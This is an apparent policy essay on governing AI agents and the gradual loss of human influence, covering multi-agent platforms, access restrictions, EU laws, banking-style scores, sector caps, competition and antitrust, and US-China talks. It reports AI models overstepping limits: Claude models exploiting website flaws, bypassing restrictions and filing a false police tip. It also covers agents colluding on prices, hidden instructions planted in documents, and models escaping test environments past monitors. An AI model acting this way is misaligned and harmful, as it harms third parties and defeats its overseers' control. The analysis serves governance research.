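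Mistakes are harder to undo once another organisation has acted on them. For example, suppose a company lowers its AI purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a long negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Staff could have cancelled the order themselves if it were internal to the company, but because the seller is a separate organisation, they need its consent or a ruling from the marketplace.

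Many of the remedies are therefore the responsibility of the platform's operator, or of the participants acting together. They can define common terms, require joint tests, keep a shared record that nobody can secretly alter, and give people time to cancel a deal before it takes effect. The operator can also watch for prices that rise together and suspend the agents involved. These rules need to bind every participant, because collusion benefits the companies whose agents collude. The operator may also need outside supervision, since a platform that earns a commission on each repair could profit from higher prices.

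### Agents that meet as strangers

Eventually, customers start sending their own AI agents to make claims. The insurer has changed nothing and may not notice, but its agents now belong to a larger multi-agent system. Reid and colleagues still count the arrangement as federated if the insurer can rely on these customers to follow its terms of use. Once an unknown agent joins, the system is operating in an open environment.

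A stranger's agent might submit a document with hidden instructions to approve a claim, or one fraudster might pose as hundreds of customers. Both problems have appeared on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Researchers found 506 attempts to plant instructions there in 72 hours. They linked the network's more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 agents each.

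The insurer can respond by limiting what its own agent does. The agent might only copy details from documents into a fixed form, treat everything it reads as information, never as instructions, and have no access to payments. These limits suit a repetitive job like claims handling, but they make the agent less flexible.

An agent with broader duties needs a way to decide whom to trust. Organisations could voluntarily adopt common standards for identity and reputation, but Reid and colleagues found that most of the infrastructure they would need is immature or missing. Nobody can make every agent carry an identity, and no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across many platforms.

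| | One organisation | Shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure for the claims agent | It guesses a missing date | Repair firms' agents raise prices together | A fraudster poses as hundreds of customers |
| Useful controls | Structured forms, approval checks, tests of the whole system | Common definitions, joint tests, monitoring of prices | Narrow access, distrust of all input, verified identities |
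| Who can apply them | The insurer | The platform operator and its members, as well as the insurer | The insurer for its own agents, and public bodies or volunteers for identities |

The framework helps identify who can fix a problem, but it does not measure how much a deployment matters. A ministry that owned all its agents would be in the easiest tier to govern, even if those agents decided every housing claim in the country. Reid and colleagues leave gradual disempowerment outside their scope.

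### Limiting access when dangerous abilities are hard to define

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) also focus more on an AI system's surroundings than on its abilities. They work at Apollo Research, one of the outside evaluators that now assess OpenAI's models. They study loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Of the 12 concrete scenarios they compared, eight were disasters that people could eventually contain, but with heavy losses, and four were permanent catastrophes such as extinction.

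They doubt that capability thresholds are ready to prevent such events. Researchers disagree about which abilities an AI system would need to cause one, which smaller skills make up those abilities, and at what level they become dangerous. Several moderate abilities might also be dangerous together. AI companies also measured the same ability in different ways. One of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research was whether a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was whether it had substantially sped up AI progress.

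Stix and colleagues recommend restricting three things that people can control without settling these questions:

- The deployment context is the task and its setting. An AI system that transcribes old military documents poses much less risk than one that helps choose targets.
- Affordances are what the system can technically reach, such as the internet or an email account.
- Permissions are what people authorise it to do with that access. For example, it might be able to read a social media site but not post there.

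The claims agent's connection to the payment system is an affordance, and its authority to pay up to $500 is a permission. Stix and colleagues would grant only the affordances and permissions that the task requires, and would check how a failure might spread to connected systems. They would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits.

They acknowledge that restrictions make AI systems less useful, so companies and governments will have growing reasons to relax them. More advanced systems might also persuade people to give them more access, or find a way around the restrictions.

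The playbook does not cover human disempowerment. Its main rule, which limits an agent to the access its task requires, would do little to prevent disempowerment because it does not limit which tasks people hand over. If a ministry asks an agent to decide housing claims, the rule allows the agent to refuse them, because the task requires that power. The review of deployment context is more promising because a ministry could use it to ask whether an agent should have the task at all.

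### When Claude's tests reached real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites, including federal, state and local government sites. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the models exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed restrictions on some public data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip that said "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area".

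The false tip Claude submitted ended up in spam, and Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal. But detecting and reporting the tip took two months, which the Philadelphia police called unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The disclosure covered both tests and internal use. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

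A rule that measured scope by customer numbers would have missed the evaluations, because they had no customers. A capability limit might have missed the police tip, since Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. These tests had a broad scope because they had access to the live web.

Removing that access was also a quick remedy. Anthropic did not have to work out why each model had misbehaved, and it controlled every evaluation, so it could apply the change to all of them. The police had far less control because they were dealing with an open environment, in which an unknown agent filled in a form meant for people.

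Tests without the live web may reveal less about how a model behaves on it. The remedy also doesn't address agents that customers send to the same websites.

A limit on access works only if it matches what a system can actually reach. In July, Anthropic reported incidents in which a misconfigured test environment gave models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, describes a monitoring system that detects when a model unexpectedly gets online or tries to escape a test, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A regulator would similarly need to check an agent's actual connections instead of relying on a description of them.

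### European laws that count users

The European Union's AI Act sets rules partly by where AI is used. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. Handling claims for spoiled food is not on the list, but an agent that does this would become high-risk if a benefits office used it to decide who gets support. The label does not depend on how many people a system serves, so a system for one small town is as "high-risk" as one for a whole country.

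The act's rules for general-purpose models do depend partly on reach. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model that took fewer, based on criteria that include its impact on the EU market and its number of registered end-users. The law presumes a high market impact once a company has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but it sets no threshold for end-users.

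A model's autonomy and use of tools are also part of scope, and the European Commission advises that either can be decisive when it designates a model.

The figure of 10,000 businesses is a useful start because it adds together many customers who might each use a model only a little. But it counts 10,000 florists writing newsletters the same as 10,000 clinics assessing patients. It could also miss many users of open-weight models, since people can download and run these without registering. And the duties fall on the company that provides the model, which may know little about what each customer does with it.

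The EU's Digital Services Act relies much more heavily on user numbers. An online platform or search engine counts as very large if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission adjusts the figure if the population changes by at least 5%. Very large services must assess risks every year, including risks to elections and fundamental rights. They must also reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

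AI services do not fit neatly into this law. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. This raised the question of whether the law should cover all of ChatGPT or only the part that searches the web. The law would not cover an insurer's AI claims agent, however many people the agent affected, because it applies to services that carry or organise other people's content.

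### What bank regulators measure besides size

Bank regulators use a broader test to judge which institutions matter most. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, gives equal weight to a bank's size, its links to other financial institutions, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity, and its activity across borders. On each measure, a bank scores 100 points for every 1% it accounts for of the total across the world's largest banks. A bank that averages at least 130 points must hold extra capital to absorb losses, and the requirement rises with its score.

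Suppose a bank has 1% of the total in four categories, including size, but 4% in services that are hard to replace, such as processing payments. It scores 160 points ((4 × 100 + 400) ÷ 5), so it must hold extra capital. If regulators looked only at size, it would score 100 and would not have to.

A similar score for AI could find important suppliers with few users. For example, a small company might run the software that checks identities for most insurers' claims agents. If it failed, claims could stop across the country.

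An average can still hide a very high score in one category. The Basel Committee caps the score for hard-to-replace services at 500 points, so a bank that scored 10 in each of the other four categories would average at most 108, even if nobody else could do its work. Regulators can use their judgement to add such a bank to the list, and an AI regulator would need the same freedom. It could also apply strict rules to any supplier with a very high score in one category.

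A more serious problem for judging gradual disempowerment is that the scores measure shares of a total. If every supplier's agents made ten times as many decisions next year, no supplier's score would change. Such scores can show which suppliers' failure would do the most damage, but not how much people have handed over to AI altogether.

Many small institutions can also fail together. More than 1,000 American savings and loan associations failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers well over $100 billion. Many were small, but they had made similar bets, using short-term deposits to fund long-term mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates rose, they all had to pay savers more while earning no more from their old loans.

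### Many deployments below the threshold

Suppose a country applies strict rules to any organisation whose AI agents decide more than 100,000 claims a year. If 500 organisations each automate 20,000, agents will decide ten million claims a year and none of the organisations will have to follow the rules. If all 500 use the same model and it wrongly refuses 2% of claims, 200,000 people will lose out. Each organisation will have only 400 of these cases, which might look like ordinary complaints.

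The government could lower the threshold to 10,000 claims. All 500 organisations would then have to follow the rules, but each would examine only its own 20,000 claims, and nobody would be responsible for examining all ten million.

Some laws already deal with people who deliberately stay below a threshold. In the United States, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split up a deposit to avoid a report. A similar rule could stop an insurer from dividing its AI agents among subsidiaries to stay below a threshold. It would not help with 500 separate organisations that each had a small system to begin with.

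Someone therefore has to add up the deployments, and how to group them depends on the danger. Counting by model would show how many people a single fault could affect. Counting by sector would show how much of the work people still do, even if every organisation used a different model.

### Registries and identities

A registry could supply these totals. The EU AI Act requires public authorities to register their use of many high-risk systems in a database that the Commission runs. But a list of systems doesn't show how much work they do, so each entry would also need the figures that a gate on total effects requires, starting with the number of decisions.

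For insurance claims, the insurance regulator would be a natural choice to run the registry, since it already collects figures from insurers. It could compare their reports with AI suppliers' sales records. This would be harder for open-weight models, which a company can run without buying anything from the developer.

Agent identities could help trace activity that no registry lists. An identity would link each agent to an accountable person or organisation, so the insurer could see that hundreds of claims came from the same source. Some payment companies already do part of this. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets shops and banks recognise when an agent has made a purchase for a cardholder.

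No widely trusted body issues identities to agents across the open internet. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to one that Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service, helped fill for websites by issuing the certificates browsers use to check that they have reached the right site. They suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to do the same for agents, but none has taken on the job.

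Withdrawing an identity is also difficult, because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might rely on it. Identities that expire quickly reduce this problem but are less suitable for agents that run for months.

Agent identities also create a privacy risk, because anyone who could link every agent to its owner could follow people's purchases and insurance claims. Cryptography may help by letting an agent prove one fact without revealing others. For example, an agent might prove that it has a verified owner but reveal the owner's name only if a court orders it.

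International experts have begun to agree on some basic practices. Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 set out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. These include giving agents as little access as possible, making their identities traceable and keeping groups of agents stable. The experts considered the practices for multi-agent systems less mature than some of the others. They concluded that no single company or institution can make agents reliable and secure, because responsibility is spread across developers, users, cloud companies and open-source projects.

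### Caps for a whole sector

Registries and identities provide information, but only a limit would stop total AI activity from growing. The limit would apply to everyone's activity combined, like the US Clean Air Act's allowance for pollution.

An insurance regulator could set two kinds of cap. The first could, for example, allow no more than 30% of the sector's claims to depend on any one model, which would limit the damage from a single fault. But insurers could meet this cap by using four models and still automate every claim. To keep people involved in deciding claims, the regulator would need to cap the total share that AI decides.

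The simplest version might require every organisation, whatever its size, to leave the same percentage of its claims to people. If each of the 500 organisations had to leave a fifth, people would decide two million of the ten million claims. No organisation could avoid the rule by staying small, and the regulator would only need to check each organisation's share rather than divide a fixed total among competitors.

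An organisation could easily satisfy this rule on paper without preserving much human judgement. It might send people only the simplest claims, so the regulator should require random selection. Staff would also have to decide these claims before seeing the agent's recommendation, or they might just approve whatever it suggests.

If the AI agents failed, people who normally handled a fifth of the claims would have five times as much work. The right share for people to handle would depend on how quickly an organisation could bring in more trained staff and how long claimants could wait. A month's delay might be acceptable for a spoiled food claim but disastrous for disability payments.

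The regulator would also need legal authority over everyone whose decisions it wanted to count. It could enforce a percentage on insurers that need its licence to operate, but it would have much less power over a foreign company whose AI agents advise people on whether to claim.

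## Can these measures survive competition?

An insurer that must have people decide a fifth of its claims may have higher costs than a foreign rival that automates them all. If customers move to the rival, people will decide fewer claims each year, even though the insurer follows the rule.

Kulveit and colleagues raise this objection against their own proposals, which include mandatory human oversight and limits on what AI systems may own. Such limits usually mean giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more companies gain by getting around them. A country that adopts them alone may also fall behind, so the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, though perhaps useful ones while people work on more robust solutions.

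### Why both insurers drop human review

Suppose two insurers share a market, and each makes $50 million a year in profit while its staff review every refused claim. If one drops this review, it saves on staff and lowers its premiums, and its profit rises by $10 million. Its rival's profit falls by $15 million, because the rival either loses customers or lowers its own premiums to keep them.

| Profit in millions of dollars | B keeps review | B drops review |
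|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A 50, B 50 | A 35, B 60 |
| A drops review | A 60, B 35 | A 45, B 45 |

If B keeps review, A makes 60 instead of 50 by dropping it. If B drops review, A makes 45 instead of 35 by doing the same. A therefore gains 10 by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it, and each makes 5 less than if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Critch's company directors, who loosened their control of an AI chief executive because they expected rivals to do so, faced a similar choice.

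The table covers only the insurers. Customers would pay lower premiums, but people whose claims the software wrongly refused would have no one to check the decision.

The result also depends on how much an insurer loses when its rival drops review. If that loss were only $5 million, each insurer would make $55 million after both dropped review, and neither would have a reason to want a rule against it. An agreement between companies can protect the public only when the companies would be better off with it. Otherwise, the pressure to keep review has to come from outside the industry.

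### What would change the choice

A fine deters an insurer from dropping review if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. If the gain is $10 million and inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine must exceed $40 million. The regulator also needs authority over both insurers, and inspectors who can tell real review from a formality.

These numbers illustrate the stopgap argument. If better AI raises the gain from dropping review to $30 million, the fine must exceed $120 million to deter companies, so a rule that worked at first could fail without anyone weakening it. Lawmakers can partly prepare for this by linking fines to company size. The EU AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 3% of a large company's worldwide revenue for most violations. But the gain from breaking a rule could still grow faster than revenue.

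Insurers could enforce an agreement without a fine. Each might deposit $12 million with an outside body and forfeit it if it dropped review. They might not need the deposit if they could watch each other. An insurer that broke the agreement would gain $10 million in the first year, but if its rival then dropped review too, it would make $5 million less in every later year than it did under the agreement. After three such years it would be worse off overall. Relying on insurers to watch each other is much less likely to work with 500 of them, because nobody could watch them all and retaliating against one would hurt the rest.

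Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose dropping review leads to 2,000 more wrongful refusals a year, each costing a claimant $8,000. An insurer that had to pay all $16 million would lose money by dropping review. If only a quarter of the victims made a successful claim, the insurer would pay $4 million and still save money by dropping review.

| Measure | Net gain from dropping review | What it requires |
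|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | |
| A $60 million fine, with a 25% chance of detection | −$5 million on average | Inspectors, and authority over every competitor |
| An agreement with a $12 million deposit | −$2 million | Willing competitors, reliable checks and legal permission |
| Liability for all $16 million of harm | −$6 million | Victims who can discover the error and prove its cause |

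Liability also does not cover disempowerment itself. If the software made no more mistakes than the reviewers, the insurer would owe nothing extra, even though people would no longer have any part in the decisions.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

AI developers face the same pressure. In July 2026, senior staff at several leading companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies on 18 September. The plaintiffs argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that subscribers will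 get less for their money.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). US courts have long protected competitors' right to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The suit therefore threatens a private agreement much more than it threatens legislation. The court would also need evidence of an actual agreement, and public statements of support may not be enough.

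Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Evan Miller, a lawyer, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Some senators, however, had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

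Most antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance. For example, the Department of Justice can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another preferred regulating AI development to changing that law.

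A third expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court case that could be a serious obstacle to AI companies agreeing privately to slow development. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept public safety as a defence. An agreement to slow AI development would rest on a similar argument. New guidance might still clarify what companies can do short of such an agreement. US agencies were already revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) appeared in July.

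Even a broad exemption would do little about gradual disempowerment. A few developers could use it to agree on a slower pace, but thousands of insurers, retailers and banks decide how far to replace people with existing models. There are far too many of them for a private agreement, so coordinating them would require a law.

Amodei argues that competition can also improve companies' behaviour, an effect he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Similarly, if enough customers would pay more for human review, an insurer would lose money by dropping it.

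This probably works better for AI developers than for insurers. People often choose an insurer years before they need to make a claim, and someone who needs housing support cannot choose another ministry. Recruitment also puts pressure on companies only while they need to attract people, so that pressure may weaken if AI systems take over more of the work of building AI.

### What the United States and China agreed

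No higher authority can fine the United States or China. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, regulation or economic planning to lose ground to countries that give more authority to AI. To resist this pressure, rival governments need an agreement that lets each check whether the others are complying.

The US and Chinese governments made a modest start after a summit in Washington in September 2026, when they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The account by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) matches the American one on both points. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super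 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He once described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and another time as covering only a "major military operation". The narrower wording might leave smaller strikes to software. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

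Such a promise is harder to verify than a limit on missile numbers, because inspectors cannot easily tell whether an officer studied a recommendation for an hour or approved it in two seconds. Even real human involvement may not prevent a disaster, as Critch's example of the faulty warning system showed.

The two countries also continued to compete. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said this competition would not affect the military agreement. He may be right, since rivals have often kept agreements when both feared an accidental war.

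Gradual disempowerment is harder to address in such talks because it might never produce an incident that would justify a call, and each government could see its own automation as an economic success.

### How much one country can do alone

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much the United States could achieve without China. In September, Amodei recommended working with China on safety while keeping controls on chip exports, but his November proposals focus on American law. He thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". He rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

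Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. The project would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

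Whether these measures can survive competition depends mainly on how long it will take to make very advanced AI safe. Suppose the US lead is eight months. A law that delayed American companies by two months would use up a quarter of it. A five-year slowdown would use up all of it and require China to slow down by at least four years and four months as well. Even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain could be longer than the lead, unless export controls extended it.

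Lifland is more convincing about the limits of acting alone, because no domestic law can safely gain several years if a rival is only months behind. But this doesn't justify delaying the smaller domestic measures, most of which he supports. His own plan risks letting China use an American pause to catch up, which would leave the United States less time to spend on safety when it resumed.

The size of the lead matters much less for many of the decisions in gradual disempowerment. A British housing office does not compete with a Chinese one for claimants, and most courts, schools and hospitals are protected from foreign competition. A government can keep people in charge of these services if it is willing to pay for them. Companies that export cars or software have less freedom to do so, because their customers can buy from companies in countries that don't require this.

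Such a choice could still make a country poorer. If it reduced annual growth from 3% to 2%, the economy would be about 18% smaller after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. Rich countries already accept differences of this kind. Germans, for example, work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans. A government that feared losing a war would probably be less willing to accept slower growth, so military uses of AI are likely to need international limits most.

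### Downloaded and copied models

An agreement between the United States and China would not recall open-weight models that companies had already published, and users can remove those models' safeguards. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China was promoting open-source AI to the rest of the world while it held its first AI dialogue with the United States. An insurer in a third country could therefore use a capable model even if both governments had told their companies not to sell it one.

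Developers can also get around a limit through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions. In 2023, Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to train a small model called Alpaca for less than $600. Alpaca did about as well as the OpenAI model in a small test of simple instructions, but later research found that such imitations copied a model's style better than its knowledge.

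Distillation can transfer real skill if developers use better examples. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from its own reasoning model, and published all six models. One beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

A company can try to stop competitors from distilling its models by checking customers' identities, looking for suspicious patterns of questions and hiding the models' reasoning. But 800,000 questions spread across 1,000 accounts is only 800 per account, which could easily look like normal business use.

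Distillation is less of a problem for limits on building stronger models, because nobody can copy a model that does not exist. Slowing the leading developers would also slow the companies that copy them. But those companies would still get closer to the frontier, so a limit on the leaders alone would achieve less over time.

A deployment rule applies no matter where a model came from. For example, a rule that people must decide a fifth of an insurer's claims applies whether the insurer bought its software from OpenAI, downloaded it or trained a copy.

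### Delays, paperwork and small companies

Limits can do harm by delaying things people need. If a medical AI system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, a gate that delayed it by six months would lead to about 500 preventable deaths. Regulators may underestimate this harm because nobody can identify the people a delayed system would have saved, whereas newspapers can interview the victims of a bad one.

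Business groups worry more about everyday costs. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (2026), Jeff Tomkowitz of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that a set of New York City bills would burden companies without giving consumers enough in return. He pointed out that the bills' broad definitions could cover customer service tools and other routine software. The Chamber speaks for companies that would have to comply, but the breadth of the definitions is a good reason to base rules on how companies use AI instead of on what counts as AI. His complaint that the bills could slow adoption is less decisive here, since a rule that keeps people involved in decisions is partly meant to slow adoption.

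Fixed costs also favour large companies. A $2 million outside audit is 0.02% of annual revenue for an insurer that takes in $10 billion, but 4% for one that takes in $50 million. Exempting small insurers would help them but would bring back the problem of many deployments that each fall below a threshold. Requiring every insurer to leave the same share of claims to people is fairer, because most of the cost grows with the number of claims.

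### Are AI companies asking for rules that protect them?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Trump administration officials made a similar accusation when they called the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shield the companies from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse", though they also proposed a way to structure safety talks.

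Large technology companies have the means to influence the rules. Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The figure does not show which rules Meta wanted, and companies also lobby to prevent regulation.

Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, as Lotz reported. A company trying to escape strict rules would usually prefer one weak national law that overrode the states, so his proposals do not look much like such an attempt. The AI Futures Project, which does not sell AI models, also supports much of his plan and wants longer waits.

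None of this proves what motivates Anthropic, and a rule can help both the public and the company that proposed it. A more useful test is whom the rule would restrict. Requiring a wait before significantly stronger models are used in research mainly restricts the companies at the frontier. Requiring an expensive licence to sell any AI model would mainly keep out newcomers, so it would deserve much more suspicion.

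### The power of whoever runs the gates

A regulator that is independent of the industry could still become too powerful. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models before release and during development, and to follow a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so weak. He still prefers it to letting companies judge themselves.

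A government could abuse such discretion by blocking a company whose models criticised it, or by keeping the best models for its own police. It might also exempt its own ministries, even though their decisions about benefits, taxes and policing affect people more than most companies' do. Citizens would then depend somewhat less on companies and more on the state, the shift of burden that Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

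England's control of printing in the seventeenth century is a useful comparison. Under a law of 1662, the government decided what people could publish, and the Stationers' Company, a guild of printers and booksellers, helped search for illegal presses. The law also protected the guild's members from competition, so both the government and the guild had reasons to keep it. But the law was temporary, and Parliament let it expire in 1695.

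An expiry date would be a sensible safeguard for AI gates too, because a government would have to justify its powers again to keep them. Companies and citizens should also be able to challenge decisions in court, and the same gates should apply to the government's own systems. These protections would make abuse harder, but they depend on courts and legislatures that people can still influence.

### What still works when others refuse

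Capability limits are the easiest of the three safeguards to evade. A government can watch the few domestic companies that have enough chips to train frontier models, but it cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model of similar ability, which could undo the limit for users everywhere. A limit on stronger models can last for years only if nearly every country able to build them agrees to it.

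Whether a stage gate survives competition depends on what it controls. A gate before training a new model has the same weakness as a capability limit, because a developer abroad can skip it. A gate that a ministry must pass before automating more housing claims can work in a single country, because the ministry cannot move abroad and has no competitors for its claimants.

Of the three measures, deployment rules can best work without universal adoption, at least for services that have to operate where their users live. They are harder to escape than capability limits but easier to satisfy on paper, so inspectors still need to check how people make the decisions.

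New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, although self-service is normal in the rest of the country. The rule costs each driver little, and few people would cross a state border to avoid it. Oregon kept a similar ban for about seventy years before largely dropping it in 2023. These rules preserve jobs more than influence, since an attendant makes no important decisions. But they suggest that the stopgap argument is too pessimistic about inexpensive limits on local services. The argument is much stronger for armies, exporters and AI developers, which can lose a great deal by holding back alone.

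## Would strengthening human influence work better than restraint?

Like New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol, a requirement that people decide a fifth of claims might preserve jobs more than influence. Restraint can slow the loss of influence without giving people new ways to use the influence they have. Other proposals would reform institutions, give people AI delegates, design AI for cooperation, or prepare society to cope with AI's effects.

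### Faster democracy and clearer laws

Kulveit and colleagues want democratic processes that are faster, more representative and more robust. A government that quickly learned what people wanted could correct a harmful use of AI before the caseworkers and their skills were gone. Gates and deployment rules also depend on voters and courts to defend them, so these reforms should appeal even to people who mainly trust restraint.

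Ireland shows that a new process can settle a question that ordinary politics has avoided. From late 2016, 99 randomly selected citizens spent five weekends on the country's near-total ban on abortion and recommended replacing it. In May 2018, 66% of voters agreed. The whole process took about a year and a half, whereas some companies replace their AI models within months.

AI might make such discussions quicker and larger. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues reported experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain. Small groups wrote their views on political questions, and an AI mediator drafted a statement they might all accept, then revised it using their criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. But nobody had to act on the statements, so the experiments tested agreement more than influence. A country that relied on one mediator would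 have to check that the mediator wasn't pushing everyone towards the same view, as the shared adviser did in Qiu and colleagues' simulation.

Kulveit and colleagues would also require AI systems, or their outputs, to be clear enough that people can deal with law, institutions and science on their own. Much legal complexity seems avoidable. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson tested more than 100 American lawyers in 2023 and found that even they understood and remembered contracts better in plain English. A second group considered the plain versions just as enforceable. Clear wording would help less if AI systems wrote more laws than anyone could read.

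Another suggestion is conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what would happen under different policies. Before a ministry automated housing claims, a parliament could open one market on next year's wrongful refusals with automation and another on refusals without it, then cancel the bets on whichever option it rejected. If traders predicted 9,000 wrongful refusals with automation and 5,000 without it, members would have a warning before they voted. But automation might not be the cause of the gap. Traders might expect the ministry to automate only if claims surged, and a surge would cause more mistakes under either policy.

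These reforms do not replace the leverage people have when institutions need them. A state that needed neither their work nor their taxes could hold frequent, well-informed votes and ignore the results. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a compelling vision of how people could keep meaningful influence alongside very capable AI. They call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to preserve human values and agency across a whole civilisation of interacting people, institutions and AI systems. This research might draw on ecology and institutional economics, but it has no results to judge yet.

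Institutional reform probably needs extra time more than the other approaches do, because people have to complete it while they still have influence. It also needs information, such as a registry showing how many claims AI decides, which would give voters something specific to argue about. Restraint could hinder reform if it gave officials broad powers over AI that voters then struggled to take back.

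### A delegate for everyone

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with the competition. Such a delegate could read a claimant's insurance policy, collect evidence and appeal against a refusal. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) point out that this help could narrow existing gaps, because paperwork is hardest on people with low incomes.

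Some alignment researchers think such a system should be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and acts as an extension of its user. They compare it to a prosthetic leg, which the wearer directs, rather than a sedan chair, whose bearers do the walking. The best argument for this approach is that if everyone had corrigible AI, people would become more capable as AI did. But corrigibility is still mostly a concept, and current agents don't reliably stay within limits, as when Claude models bypassed restrictions on government websites. A corrigible system would also have obeyed Critch's directors when they told it to check in less often.

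Delegates could also turn contests between people into contests between their agents. Sharp and colleagues describe three sources of inequality: whether a person has an agent, how good it is, and how many agents the person can run. An insurer could have an advantage over a claimant in all three.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of agent quality. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy or sell, and each employee's agent received $100 to spend. The agents then traded in an office marketplace without consulting anyone, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the actual goods, and one ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

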